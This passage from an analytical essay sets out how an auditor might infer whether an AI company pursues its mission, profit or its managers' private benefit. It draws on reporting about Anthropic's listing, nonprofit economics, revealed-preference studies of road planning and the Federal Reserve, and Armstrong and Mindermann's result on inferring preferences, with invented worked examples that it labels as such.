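A mission starts to predict what an organisation will do when serving it means giving up something the organisation would keep if it had a different goal. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites the view of Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, that the real test for Anthropic will come if and when public benefit becomes costly.

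To be evidence of a mission, a sacrifice has to be larger than a purely commercial company would make for the good publicity, and it has to bear on the behaviour we want to predict. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At a valuation above $1 trillion, that stock is worth at least $50 billion, which is a large enough sacrifice to be evidence that somebody there wants more than a financial return. But it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would delay a dangerous model, because a company can give away that much money and still release its models on schedule.

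For three invented cases, the predictions might look like this.

| Situation | Mission | Profit | Managers' private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model fails a danger test just before a rival's launch | Delay, and accept the lost sales | Delay only if lawsuits and lost customers would cost more | Launch if executives are about to sell shares |
| A customer offers a large contract for a use the company has called harmful | Refuse | Accept, unless staff or other customers would leave | Accept if it brings prestige or influence |
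| A supplier that the chief executive part-owns wants some work | Invite rival bids | Invite rival bids | Give it the work |

Mission and profit make the same prediction about the supplier, so a fair tender can't tell them apart.

Real promises are usually too vague to fail until someone makes them more specific. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei, on the day of the listing, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe and will remain under human control. He did not specify a test, a level of confidence or an outsider who could disagree. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will slow down the most advanced AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

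Suppose Anthropic's safety staff ask for two more months and no rival will wait. Amodei's promise implies that Anthropic will wait anyway. If it launches on schedule, someone should have to explain why the extra two months were unnecessary. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) recounts that the founders held Claude back before ChatGPT came out, but they had no public shareholders then.

### Revenue as a means to the mission

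AI companies have a good argument that their revenue doesn't prove they care only about money. Advanced models are extremely expensive to train and run, so a company needs a great deal of money to influence how the technology turns out. Altman wrote in his letter that OpenAI needs hundreds of billions of dollars, and may eventually need trillions, to make its services available to everybody. Amodei has argued that not building the technology either denies humanity its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore aims to build carefully and succeed commercially.

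If that is right, a company devoted to its mission would raise money, seek customers and try to stay at the frontier, much as a company devoted to profit would. Lévesque concludes that the leading AI companies all ultimately settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. Fundraising and growth can't establish that conclusion, because both goals predict them. For the same reason, a company that says its mission requires growth can't offer that growth as proof of its devotion to humanity.

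The argument for staying at the frontier becomes an excuse if it justifies every decision. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Many people who worry about AI consider getting AI to improve AI the most dangerous thing a developer could do. If the argument justifies even that, its defenders should be able to say in advance what it would not justify.

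If the companies refused to wait when they could easily afford to, that would count against them. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. It reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter. If it delayed a model by two months and lost a tenth of its revenue during that time, it would lose about $1.1 billion, or less than 1% of its cash. The cost could be much higher if customers left for good, and Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers far more than it has in the bank. Still, a lack of money would not be a good enough explanation for refusing a delay of that size.

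It would also count against them if they became richer but no more patient. Amodei said that the listing put Anthropic in a stronger financial position and so strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that he expects pressure the other way, because the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits. Anthropic's delays and launches over the next few years should favour one of these predictions, provided that somebody compares similarly dangerous models.

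Another bad sign would be opposition to a rule that slowed every developer equally. Such a rule would remove the worry that a less careful developer will get ahead, which is much of the case for racing. The company could still have honest objections to how a particular rule would work, so its stated reasons and any alternative it proposed would matter.

Sceptics also have to say what would change their minds. If they explain every profitable decision as greed and every costly one as marketing, no evidence could disprove their theory. If a company gave up a large sum where few people would hear of it, or where the publicity was bad, that should count against the view that its real goal is profit.

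### Why a selfish founder might start a nonprofit

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) shows why even an entirely self-interested founder might give up the right to take profits. OpenAI's founders gave up that right by starting it as a nonprofit, which looks like evidence that they were committed to its mission but may not be.

In their model, a founder sells something whose quality a court cannot verify, such as care in a nursing home. The customer pays before the founder chooses the quality.

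1. The founder of a for-profit firm keeps every dollar saved by cutting quality.
2. The founder of a nonprofit can take a surplus only as perks, such as better offices and longer holidays. A dollar of perks is worth d to the founder, where d is less than $1.
3. Cutting quality therefore pays the nonprofit founder less, but does the same damage to the founder's reputation, so the nonprofit founder cuts less.
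4. Customers foresee this and pay the nonprofit a higher price.

Let c′(q) be the cost of one more unit of quality q, and let b be what the founder loses in reputation for each unit held back. The for-profit founder chooses the quality at which c′(q) = b, and the nonprofit founder chooses the quality at which c′(q) = b/d. Because d is less than 1, b/d is bigger than b, so the nonprofit's quality is higher.

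The founder has to weigh the higher price against the value lost by taking perks instead of cash. In an example with invented numbers, the ideal quality is 10 units. Customers pay $100 for that quality and $10 less for each unit they expect to be missing. Producing q units costs q²/2 dollars, each missing unit costs the founder $4 in reputation, and a dollar of perks is worth 80 cents to the founder.

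| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4 units | 5 units |
| Price | $40 | $50 |
| Production cost | $8 | $12.50 |
| Surplus | $32 | $37.50 |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | $32 | $30 |
| Loss of reputation | $24 | $20 |
| Founder's net gain | $8 | $10 |

This founder cares about nobody else and still chooses the nonprofit.

The term b can also stand for a founder's real concern for customers. Glaeser and Shleifer find that, under a technical condition, founders with a higher b are more likely to choose nonprofit status. Choosing nonprofit status is some evidence of good intentions, but selfish founders also have reasons to choose it. The model also predicts that the nonprofit form becomes less attractive as a business becomes more profitable, because the founder would have to take more money as perks. OpenAI's restructuring fits that prediction, but it fits OpenAI's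 own explanation, that it needed capital, just as well.

Public benefit status is even weaker evidence, because a public benefit corporation can pay out its profits, and the model depends entirely on a restriction against doing so. The status may carry some cost, since Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that it could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock. But it also gives directors more freedom from shareholders, which many executives would like for reasons unrelated to benefiting humanity.

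Legal protections are also less informative if the people they restrain can remove them. NPR reports that Anthropic's seven founders could dissolve its Long-Term Benefit Trust if they all agreed and had a majority of the shareholders' votes. This supports Mowshowitz's claim that the founders and their allies can overrule the trust, although getting seven people to agree is a real obstacle.

### Companies that signed a promise

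Three AI companies are too few to show whether stated good intentions predict good conduct. The Business Roundtable's 2019 statement in favour of stakeholders provides a larger test, because 181 chief executives signed it. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) checks whether the signatories' companies behaved better than others.

The study compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, weighted so that the two groups were alike on average in size, profitability, growth, debt and several other respects. It then counted penalties of more than $5,000 for breaking federal laws, using 2018 as the year before the statement and 2020 as the year after.

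Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than similar companies to have committed a violation. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. Signatories also had higher direct and energy-related carbon emissions per dollar of revenue, received more government subsidies aimed at individual firms, and spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying. The lobbying gap was much smaller when only companies that lobby were compared. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no difference on several other measures, including chief executives' pay, board independence and major labour settlements.

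They found no relative improvement in violations after the signing either, even when they added data for 2021. Two years is a short time to change a large company. Regulators may also watch famous companies more closely, which could account for part of the gap in violations, though it is harder to see how closer scrutiny would hide an improvement.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, defend the statement as a meaningful signal. They argue that executives who sign it and then act against it look dishonest. Insincere executives run a greater risk of this, so sincere ones should be more willing to sign. They found that signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to stop doing business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Signatories also scored higher in commercial ratings of how they treated employees, communities and the environment,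 and some of these ratings later improved.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories got higher ratings, but they distrust the ratings because their earlier work found that scores rise with how much a company discloses and are unrelated to its violations or emissions. Dammann and Lawrence reply that this doesn't matter for their purpose as long as investors care about the ratings. That is a fair defence of the claim that signing helps investors predict ratings, but an auditor wants to know how companies treat people. The violations and the departures from Russia are better evidence of that. These two kinds of evidence conflict, and the Russian effect is slight, so a signature on a statement like this shouldn't change anyone's estimate of a company's goals by much.

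### Adding up the evidence

An auditor can combine several pieces of evidence using the *likelihood ratio* of each, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Evidence with a ratio near 1 does little to favour either hypothesis, even if it sounds impressive.

An auditor has three hypotheses about what an imaginary AI company pursues: its mission, profit, or its managers' private benefit. Each starts with a probability of one third. For each piece of evidence, the auditor multiplies every hypothesis's current probability by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. All the numbers here are invented.

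| | Mission | Profit | Private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of adopting public benefit status | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Probability afterwards | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| Chance of refusing a large contract on principle | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability afterwards | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| Chance of an untendered deal with a firm the chief executive part-owns | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
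| Probability afterwards | 29% | 9% | 62% |

Public benefit status barely changes the probabilities, because the company would probably adopt it whatever its goals. The refused contract is five times as likely under mission as under profit, so mission becomes by far the most likely goal. The deal is six times as likely under private benefit as under mission, which makes private benefit the most likely. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final result, but an auditor who stopped after the contract would have concluded that the company was pursuing its mission.

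The result depends on the inputs. If the chance of such a deal under private benefit were 0.15 instead of 0.30, private benefit would end up at 45% and mission at 42%, close to a tie. Writing the inputs down at least lets people see which number they disagree about.

Multiplying also assumes that each piece of evidence is new. Suppose the company announces the refused contract, and a month later a magazine praises its courage. An auditor who counts the praise as a second refusal multiplies by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 again. Mission then finishes at 52% and private benefit at 45%, so mission leads again because the auditor counted one event twice. Counting the deal twice, perhaps because two newspapers reported it, would raise private benefit to 89%.

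Even a real second refusal may add little evidence. If the company has a policy against a whole class of contracts, then once it has refused one it will probably refuse the next, whatever led it to adopt the policy. The auditor should ask how likely the second refusal was, given the first, under each hypothesis. If the probability is 0.9 under all three, the second refusal doesn't change how likely each hypothesis is.

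The three hypotheses also leave out the obvious possibility that the chief executive sincerely serves the mission except where personal investments are involved. If the three pieces of evidence have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 under this fourth hypothesis, and all four hypotheses start out equally likely, it ends up at 64%. But anyone can design a hypothesis to fit evidence they have already seen, so this one should probably start lower. If it starts at 10% and the other three share the rest equally, it ends up at 37%, just behind private benefit at 39%.

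## Estimating an objective from an organisation's choices

The probabilities in that example were guesses, because nobody has a record of how often mission-driven AI companies turn down large contracts. An auditor can do better than guess when an organisation has made the same kind of decision many times. The auditor writes down an objective with an unknown number in it, such as the weight on revenue, and finds the value that best fits the decisions. Economists have done this with charities' fundraising budgets, a state's freeway routes and the private meetings of a central bank.

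### The last dollar of fundraising

Suppose a charity is deciding how much to spend on fundraising. It spends in blocks of $100,000, and each block raises less than the one before because the charity approaches its keenest donors first.

| Fundraising so far | Donations from the latest $100,000 | Total donations | Left for the charity's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
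| $200,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 | $400,000 |
| $400,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 | $350,000 |
| $500,000 | $0 | $750,000 | $250,000 |

A *service maximiser* is a nonprofit that maximises what it can spend on its work. It stops spending on fundraising at $300,000, because each further dollar would raise less than a dollar. A *budget maximiser*, which maximises its total revenue, continues to $400,000, where another dollar would raise nothing. An auditor can therefore tell them apart by the return on the last dollar they spend on fundraising.

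The average return would be misleading. After spending $400,000 on fundraising, the charity has raised an average of $1.88 per dollar spent, but the last $100,000 brought in only $50,000.

Steinberg (1986), in *The Revealed Objective Functions of Nonprofit Firms*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Brooks (2005), in *What Do Nonprofit Organizations Seek?*, gives a version that starts from one equation:

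u = αS + (1 − α)TR

Here u is what the managers are trying to maximise, S is spending on services and TR is total revenue. The weight α is 1 for a pure service maximiser, 0 for a pure budget maximiser and between 0 and 1 for a mixture. The rest of the method has four steps.

1. Total revenue is donations, D, which depend on fundraising, F, plus earned income, X. So TR = D(F) + X.
2. The nonprofit keeps no profit, so whatever it doesn't spend on fundraising goes on services. So S = D(F) + X − F.
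3. Putting both into the first equation gives u = D(F) + X − αF.
4. The managers raise F until one more dollar adds nothing to u. At that point D′(F) = α, where D′(F) is what the last dollar of fundraising brings in.

The return on the last dollar therefore equals the weight on services. If that dollar brings in 60 cents, the managers put 60% of the weight on services and 40% on size. But Brooks counts administration as a service, so a charity that spent its surplus on expensive offices would look the same as one that spent it on the poor.

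Steinberg used data from four American metropolitan areas in the 1970s, while Brooks used the 2001 tax returns of 189,881 nonprofits across the country. Brooks estimated how much more a nonprofit received in donations and government grants when it spent more on fundraising, after allowing for its spending on services and the state where it was located.

| Sector | Steinberg's conclusion | Brooks's return on the last dollar |
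|---|---|---|
| Arts | Service maximisers | $1.85 |
| Education | Service maximisers | $1.32 |
| Health | Budget maximisers | $2.61 |
| Social welfare | Service maximisers | $0.03 |
| All nonprofits | None | $2.91 |

Steinberg also looked at research organisations, but could not place them anywhere on the scale.

A return of $2.91 makes no sense in the model. It would require α to be 2.91 and the weight on total revenue to be −1.91, so the managers would have to dislike revenue for its own sake. Brooks suggests that the managers may want something the equation leaves out, such as quality, but he thinks it more likely that they are service maximisers who don't raise enough money. Staff may feel that heavy fundraising doesn't suit the mission, donors may consider it wasteful, and government grants may forbid it.

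His preferred explanation is plausible but generous. A nonprofit that could raise $2.91 by spending a dollar on fundraising, and doesn't, forgoes money that could help its beneficiaries. Managers who neglected fundraising because they found it tedious would produce the same figure, and Jensen and Meckling worried about this kind of neglect.

The figure for all nonprofits is also higher than the figure for any sector, including the $1.80 for organisations outside these four, so it can't be an average of them. It comes from a separate calculation, which assumes that donations respond to fundraising and to service spending in the same way in every sector. A hospital and a theatre company probably differ in both respects, so the sector figures are more reliable than the overall one.

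These estimates can change a lot with the data used. Brooks estimated the arts figure again from returns for 2000, which had more detailed costs, so he could separate administration and other costs from spending on programmes. The estimated return fell from $1.85 to $1.05, and he could not rule out that it was exactly $1. Arts organisations went from not fitting the model to being nearly perfect service maximisers. The 2000 sample also contained more small organisations, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from separating the costs.

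If we take the 3 cents for social welfare at face value, these organisations keep raising money until it stops paying, as budget maximisers would. Brooks suggests other explanations: this year's fundraising might bring in donations for years to come, or the organisations might be building up savings, or they might just be bad at fundraising. The government grants in his data may also complicate the inference, because social welfare organisations got about half their revenue from government in 1997, and asking donors for more money doesn't help them win government contracts, such as one to run a homeless shelter.

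Steinberg reached the opposite conclusion about health and social welfare. The two studies are 25 years apart and cover different places, so both could be right. Still, an auditor should hesitate before calling any particular hospital a budget maximiser.

The method also assumes that fundraising brings in donations and not the other way round. Brooks defends this with records from 63 public radio stations, where earlier fundraising predicted later donations but earlier donations did not predict later fundraising. This evidence helps, but radio stations are a small part of the nonprofit sector. Researchers have also found that nonprofits are especially likely to misstate donations and fundraising costs, the two figures the method depends on most.

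A for-profit AI company's sales budget allows a similar test. A company that wants profit should stop spending on advertising and discounts once another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of profit before that cost, while one that wants size will keep spending. But a company that loses money on its newest customers can always argue that it will earn the money back from them later. Brooks makes the same allowance for social welfare groups, and in a fast-growing market the claim may well be true.

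### Choosing one route and rejecting the others

Many decisions, such as which route a freeway will take, are choices among separate options, so there is no last dollar of spending to examine. In 1965, a Berkeley graduate student studying how California's highway department made such choices asked the economist Daniel McFadden for help, according to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*. McFadden had worked out a solution by 1968 and published it in 1976.

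In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1976) looks for a rule that fits a government department's past choices, as if the department had been following it. Nobody at the department needs to have heard of the rule.

His tool, the *logit model*, works like this:

1. Give each route a score by multiplying its measured features, such as construction cost and benefit to drivers, by unknown weights and adding up the results.
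2. Add a random amount to each score to stand for everything the researcher can't see, such as an engineer's hunch about the soil.
3. Assume that the department picks the route with the highest total.
4. Find the weights that make the department's actual choices as probable as possible.

If the random amounts are independent and follow a certain bell-like curve, the chance of picking route j is

P(j) = e^V(j) / (e^V(1) + e^V(2) + … + e^V(J))

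where V(j) is the score of route j before the random amount, and J is the number of routes. When there are only two options, this simplifies. The logarithm of the odds on the first option, or its *log-odds*, is its score minus the score of the second.

The weights give the department's implicit prices. If a million dollars of cost lowers a route's score by 2 and saving a family's house raises it by 1, the department acts as if saving the house were worth half a million dollars.

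McFadden tested how the department combined benefits and costs, what value it put on indirect effects, and whether politics influenced the routes. *Relating cost-benefit analysis results with transport project decisions in the Netherlands* (Annema, Frenken and colleagues, 2017) reports that he found economic criteria, particularly the ratio of benefits to costs, mainly explained the routes chosen from 1958 to 1966. Politics could still have decided some of those routes.

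So an official could reasonably have claimed that the department put freeways where they did the most good for the money. Researchers who have since tried similar tests elsewhere have mostly found less support for the official account.

*Barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities* (Fridstrøm and Elvik, 1997) found that costs and benefits had only a marginal effect on the priorities of Norway's regional road administrators, and the paper's models explained only a small share of the decisions. *Political Incentives and Transportation Funding* (Krol, 2015) describes an American grant programme from 2009 that was supposed to select projects mainly by their expected net benefits. Researchers examined 154 applications, 51 of which were funded. Neither the quality of an application's benefit-cost analysis nor the likelihood that its benefits exceeded its costs made a statistically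 significant difference to whether it was funded.

Krol concludes that the programme's leaders essentially ignored the analysis and may have followed politics instead. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. It is easier to show that an organisation's stated criterion doesn't predict its choices than to show what does, and with 154 applications a modest effect could go unnoticed.

Sweden provides a better test, because different people chose different projects from the same pool. In *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, Eliasson and Lundberg (2010) examined 479 road and rail projects proposed for 2010 to 2021 and measured each by its net benefit per krona invested.

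| Projects | Average net benefit per krona |
|---|---|
| All 479 | 0.41 |
| Chosen by the government at the start | 0.45 |
| Added to the main plan by planners | 0.91 |
| Left out altogether | 0.01 |

The government's choices were barely better than a random selection, while the planners' were more than twice as good as the average. Most of the government's projects came from the previous plan, so ministers may have been keeping old promises, which is also a goal. A single objective estimated for "Sweden" would have described neither the government nor the planners.

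Eliasson and Lundberg also inferred the planners' implicit prices from their choices. The planners gave more weight to freight and less to traffic safety than the official values did, and the researchers could find this without any planner admitting it. An auditor of an AI company would want this kind of result, because every company says it cares about safety and the disagreement is over how much.

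*Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015) found that governments in Sweden and Norway tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support.

In a Dutch study, Annema and colleagues collected 454 versions of transport projects and found no significant link between a version's net value and whether politicians chose it, though a positive value did help to keep a version from outright rejection. They had to leave out all 50 versions that involved road pricing because politicians rejected every one, even though about 85% had a positive net value. Higher net value never changed the decision, so there was no trade-off to measure, and the rejections look more like the result of a rule against charging drivers.

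### Putting a price on a risk point

Suppose that an AI company keeps a record of every model it has considered releasing, with the revenue it expected and a risk score from its safety team. An auditor fits a logit model to the decisions and finds

log-odds of release = 0.8R − 0.4K

where R is expected revenue in hundreds of millions of dollars and K is the risk score. All of this is invented.

| Expected revenue | Risk score | Log-odds | Chance of release |
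|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| $300 million | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| $300 million | 8 | −0.8 | 31% |
| $400 million | 6 | 0.8 | 69% |

Two extra risk points reduce the chance of release from 69% to 50%, and another $100 million of revenue raises it back to 69%. One risk point therefore offsets $50 million of revenue. The auditor gets the same answer by dividing 0.4 by 0.8 and multiplying by $100 million.

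Whether $50 million is reckless depends on how much expected harm a risk point represents. Suppose each point adds one chance in 1,000 of a serious accident. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million, and the company is valuing the risk at five times the expected harm. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the company is counting only 5 cents of every dollar of expected harm.

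The price comes from the ratio of the two weights, so it would be the same if they were 8 and 4, or 0.08 and 0.04. The size of the weights shows how much revenue and risk explain the decisions. With weights of 8 and 4, the company would almost certainly release the model in the top row. With 0.08 and 0.04, the chance would be 52%, and most releases would depend on something the auditor hasn't measured.

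An auditor would also need many decisions. With only 20, and risk scores that have a standard deviation of two points, the margin of error on the 0.4 estimate is about 0.5 either way, so the company might weigh risk twice as heavily as estimated or ignore it. With 200 decisions, the margin falls to about 0.15. A developer won't release 200 major models, but it may make 200 smaller decisions about who gets early access, which features to switch on and which safeguards to relax.

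The options must also be genuinely different. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, gives the example of people who choose evenly between a pony and a bicycle. If they are also offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, about half should still choose the pony, but the logit formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third. Similarly, an auditor could raise the predicted chance of release from a half to two-thirds just by listing "release on Tuesday" and "release on Thursday" as separate options alongside "don't release".

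A harder problem is that the decision may determine the risk score. If executives badly want to release a model, the safety team may find reasons to give it a 4 instead of a 6. The records will then show a company that mostly releases low-risk models, and the estimated price of a risk point will be too high. Krol describes a similar problem in public works. He cites research on 258 transport projects whose costs overran by 28% on average, and other research in which rail projects carried about half the forecast traffic. He thinks the errors were too consistent to be honest mistakes. The auditor should find out who wrote the scores, when, and whether anybody asked them to change a number.

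### What made central bankers gloomy

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank, had no official inflation target before 2012. Most outsiders assumed it wanted 2%. *Taking the Fed at its Word* (Shapiro and Wilson, 2021) uses what members said in private to estimate what the committee wanted.

Using interest rates, as earlier economists did, would have required knowing how the committee's members thought the economy worked. A small rise in rates might come from members who hardly mind inflation, or from members who mind it a great deal and expect a small rise to cure it. Rates were also stuck near zero from 2008 to 2015, so the committee couldn't have cut them much further even if it had wanted to.

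The committee eventually publishes full transcripts of its meetings. Shapiro and Wilson assumed that members sound gloomier when inflation is further from where they want it.

1. For each member at each meeting, take the share of negative words and subtract the share of positive words, using lists designed for financial writing. Call the result N.
2. Assume that N rises with the square of the gap between inflation, π, and an unknown target, π*. So N = δ(π − π*)² + other influences, where δ measures how strongly the members react.
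3. Multiply out the square. This gives δπ² − 2δπ*π, plus a constant.
4. Estimate the weight on π², which is δ, and the weight on π, which we can call θ. Since θ = −2δπ*, the target is π* = −θ/2δ.

If δ came out as 1 and θ as −3, for example, the target would be 1.5%, the inflation rate at which members sounded least gloomy. Shapiro and Wilson gave each member a separate baseline, because some people sound gloomier than others whatever the inflation rate. They took their inflation figures from forecasts that the central bank's staff had prepared before each meeting, so the discussion could not have influenced the figures.

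The data contain 1,676 observations from 2000 to 2011, each of one speaker at one meeting. The estimated inflation target was about 1.5% (1.25% to 1.55% across the main versions), while actual inflation averaged about 1.8%. Someone who judged the committee by its results would have concluded that it wanted roughly 2%, but most members would have preferred less.

Counting words is a crude way to measure mood. "Inflation declined last month" counts as negative because "declined" is on the list of negative words, even if the speaker is pleased. When Shapiro and Wilson removed phrases like this, the results barely changed. They also asked 14 research assistants to read a sample of the transcripts and rate each speaker's tone. The correlation between those ratings and the word counts was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That is too weak to judge one person's mood on a given day,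 but the errors matter less across a thousand speeches.

The members' tone also responded to economic growth and the stock market, but hardly at all to how far unemployment was from its normal level. They may have cared about growth and share prices for their own sake, or treated both as early signs of future unemployment. Shapiro and Wilson don't choose between these explanations, though some of their evidence favours the first. An executive who sounds miserable after a bad month for revenue is similarly hard to interpret, since they may want the money itself or what it would pay for.

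The committee announced a target of 2% in January 2012, but individual members' statements suggest that this does not refute the 1.5% estimate. In *The Evolution of the FOMC's Explicit Inflation Target* (2019), Shapiro and Wilson searched the transcripts for statements in which members named the inflation rate they wanted, and found 58.

| Preferred inflation rate | Statements |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 |
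| 1.5% | 20 |
| About 1.75% | 9 |
| 2% | 27 |

More statements favoured 2% than any other rate, but support changed over time. Before 2009, all but one of the statements in favour of 2% came from a single member, Frederic Mishkin. In March 2007, the chairman, Ben Bernanke, asked members what the target should be if they had one. Four wanted 1.5%, three wanted something between 1.5% and 2%, two wanted 1%, and Mishkin wanted 2%. Counting the middle three as 1.75%, the average was just over 1.5%, although six of the ten wanted something other than 1.5%.

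By January 2009, during a deep recession, seven of the ten members who named a rate wanted 2%. Most of them had earlier asked for less, so the committee's goal moved at least partly because members changed their minds, not just because new people joined. Shapiro and Wilson also applied their word-counting method to the summaries of meetings from 2012 to 2019 and got 2%.

To check the method, they split the observations by what each speaker had said about the target. The target implied by each group's tone was close to the one its members favoured, whether 1.5% or 2%. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a statistical estimate matches what people actually wanted, because Steinberg, Brooks and McFadden had nothing comparable to check against.

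### Using the methods on one company

Brooks's method is the hardest to apply to one company, because he found the return on fundraising by comparing thousands of organisations. A single company would have to vary its own spending and measure the results. Many companies run such tests on advertising and prices, so an auditor with access to the results could estimate what the last dollar spent brings in, over a period long enough for new customers to pay for themselves. This estimate would help distinguish a company that wants profit from one that wants size, but it would reveal little about safety.

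McFadden's method is more promising, since the California highway department was itself a single organisation. To use it on an AI company's releases, an auditor would need:

- every option that the company considered, including models that it dropped before the final meeting;
- the revenue forecasts and risk scores as they stood before the decision, preferably from people who had no stake in the release;
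- each decision-maker's recommendation or vote;
- a note of any law, contract or shortage of computing power that ruled an option out.

Models that were dropped early matter because a safety team may stop the most dangerous ones long before anyone votes. If the records contain only the models that reached a vote, the risk scores will all be fairly low, and the company may seem not to care about differences in risk.

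Outsiders usually have the half of the evidence that the Dutch road-pricing records lack. They see the models a company released and hear about a few of those it held back, so nearly every decision in their data is a decision to release. They can't estimate how much weight the company gives to risk from such data, however many releases they study.

Shapiro and Wilson's method could also work on one company if somebody recorded who said what at its meetings and kept the figures everyone had seen beforehand. It would take more meetings than the 1,676 observations suggest, because all the members at a meeting faced the same inflation rate, so ten gloomy speakers on the same day provide much less information than ten gloomy meetings. An executive team that met weekly would hold about 100 meetings in two years, but it might discuss failed safety tests in only a handful.

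Public statements can't replace evidence from an organisation's choices, because companies write them for customers, investors and regulators. Private records have a similar but smaller problem, because executives who expect a lawsuit will watch what they say in meetings. An auditor should therefore trust records of what executives said before they knew that anyone would check.

With both kinds of record, the auditor could check one against the other. In the invented company, the release decisions imply that avoiding one risk point is worth $50 million. Suppose its executives sound as gloomy in meetings about missing a revenue forecast by $5 million as they do about one extra risk point. Judging by their tone, they care about risk only a tenth as much as their decisions imply. They may act more cautiously than they talk, or something other than their own preferences, such as a regulator or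 the threat of resignations, may be holding the releases back.

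## Telling goals apart from constraints and mistakes

Every method for estimating an objective assumes something about how an organisation turns its goals into decisions. If the legislature had quietly ruled out California's best freeway routes, or the highway department's engineers had kept making the same error, McFadden's weights would have described a goal that nobody held. This is an *identification* problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well.

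Suppose an AI company has always tested its models for six weeks before release. A rival launches a strong model, and the company cuts testing to two weeks. Its managers may not care about the risk. They may believe everybody is safer with a careful company in the lead, and accept some risk to stay there. Or they may care a great deal but plan badly, having promised customers a release date before asking the testers how long they needed.

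### One action, many goals

Watching the company for longer will not necessarily settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the product of two hidden things. One is a reward function, R, which scores every action in every situation. The other is a planner, p, which turns the reward function into a policy, π, meaning a full list of what the person would do in each situation. So

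p(R) = π

The observer wants to know the goal, R, but sees only the behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible R fits π, even if the observer knows π perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching. The proof is very simple. Any goal can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever goal it is given.

Applied to the company, the result allows all of these explanations for the cut to two weeks.

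| What the company wants | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Revenue, with no weight on risk | Chooses well |
| A safer industry | Chooses well, believing that a careful leader makes everyone safer |
| Safe models of its own | Plans badly |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of responses |
| To do exactly what it does | Chooses well |
| To lose revenue | Always picks the option that serves its goal worst |

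Nobody would believe in a company that wants to lose money and fails every time, but no decision it makes could refute the theory.

The usual way to rule out silly theories is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the goal and the planner. Any goal and planner that together reproduce the behaviour must contain roughly as much information as the behaviour itself. The theory that an organisation wants nothing and follows a list of actions needs only the list and a line of code, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the company that wants to lose revenue, also adds only a line.

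A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to include how strongly the digits affected each person, and why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

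This last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with arguments about psychology, not a proof. The result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Even if sensible explanations turned out to be short, simplicity couldn't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others tend to want and what counts as a reasonable decision, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. An auditor needs some too, and should write them down. Three modest ones would be that a company prefers more money to less when nothing else changes, that executives understood the reports they signed, and that honest planning errors go in both directions.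 Bad planning would then be a believable excuse if the company's schedules sometimes left the testers with three weeks to spare, but much less believable if every error shortened the testing.

The auditor can also look at how the company reached its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting as if he had that pair, but Alice stays in. She may want to win money, in which case she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, in which case she judges her chance from his behaviour and stays in if it is below a half. Her decision fits both goals, but seeing how she made it would show which one she has.

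For the AI company, the equivalent would be the papers for the meeting where it decided to cut the testing. They might estimate what could go wrong if four weeks of testing were skipped, or only how many customers the rival would take. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the labels mean what they appear to mean. A column headed "risk" might measure the chance of bad publicity.

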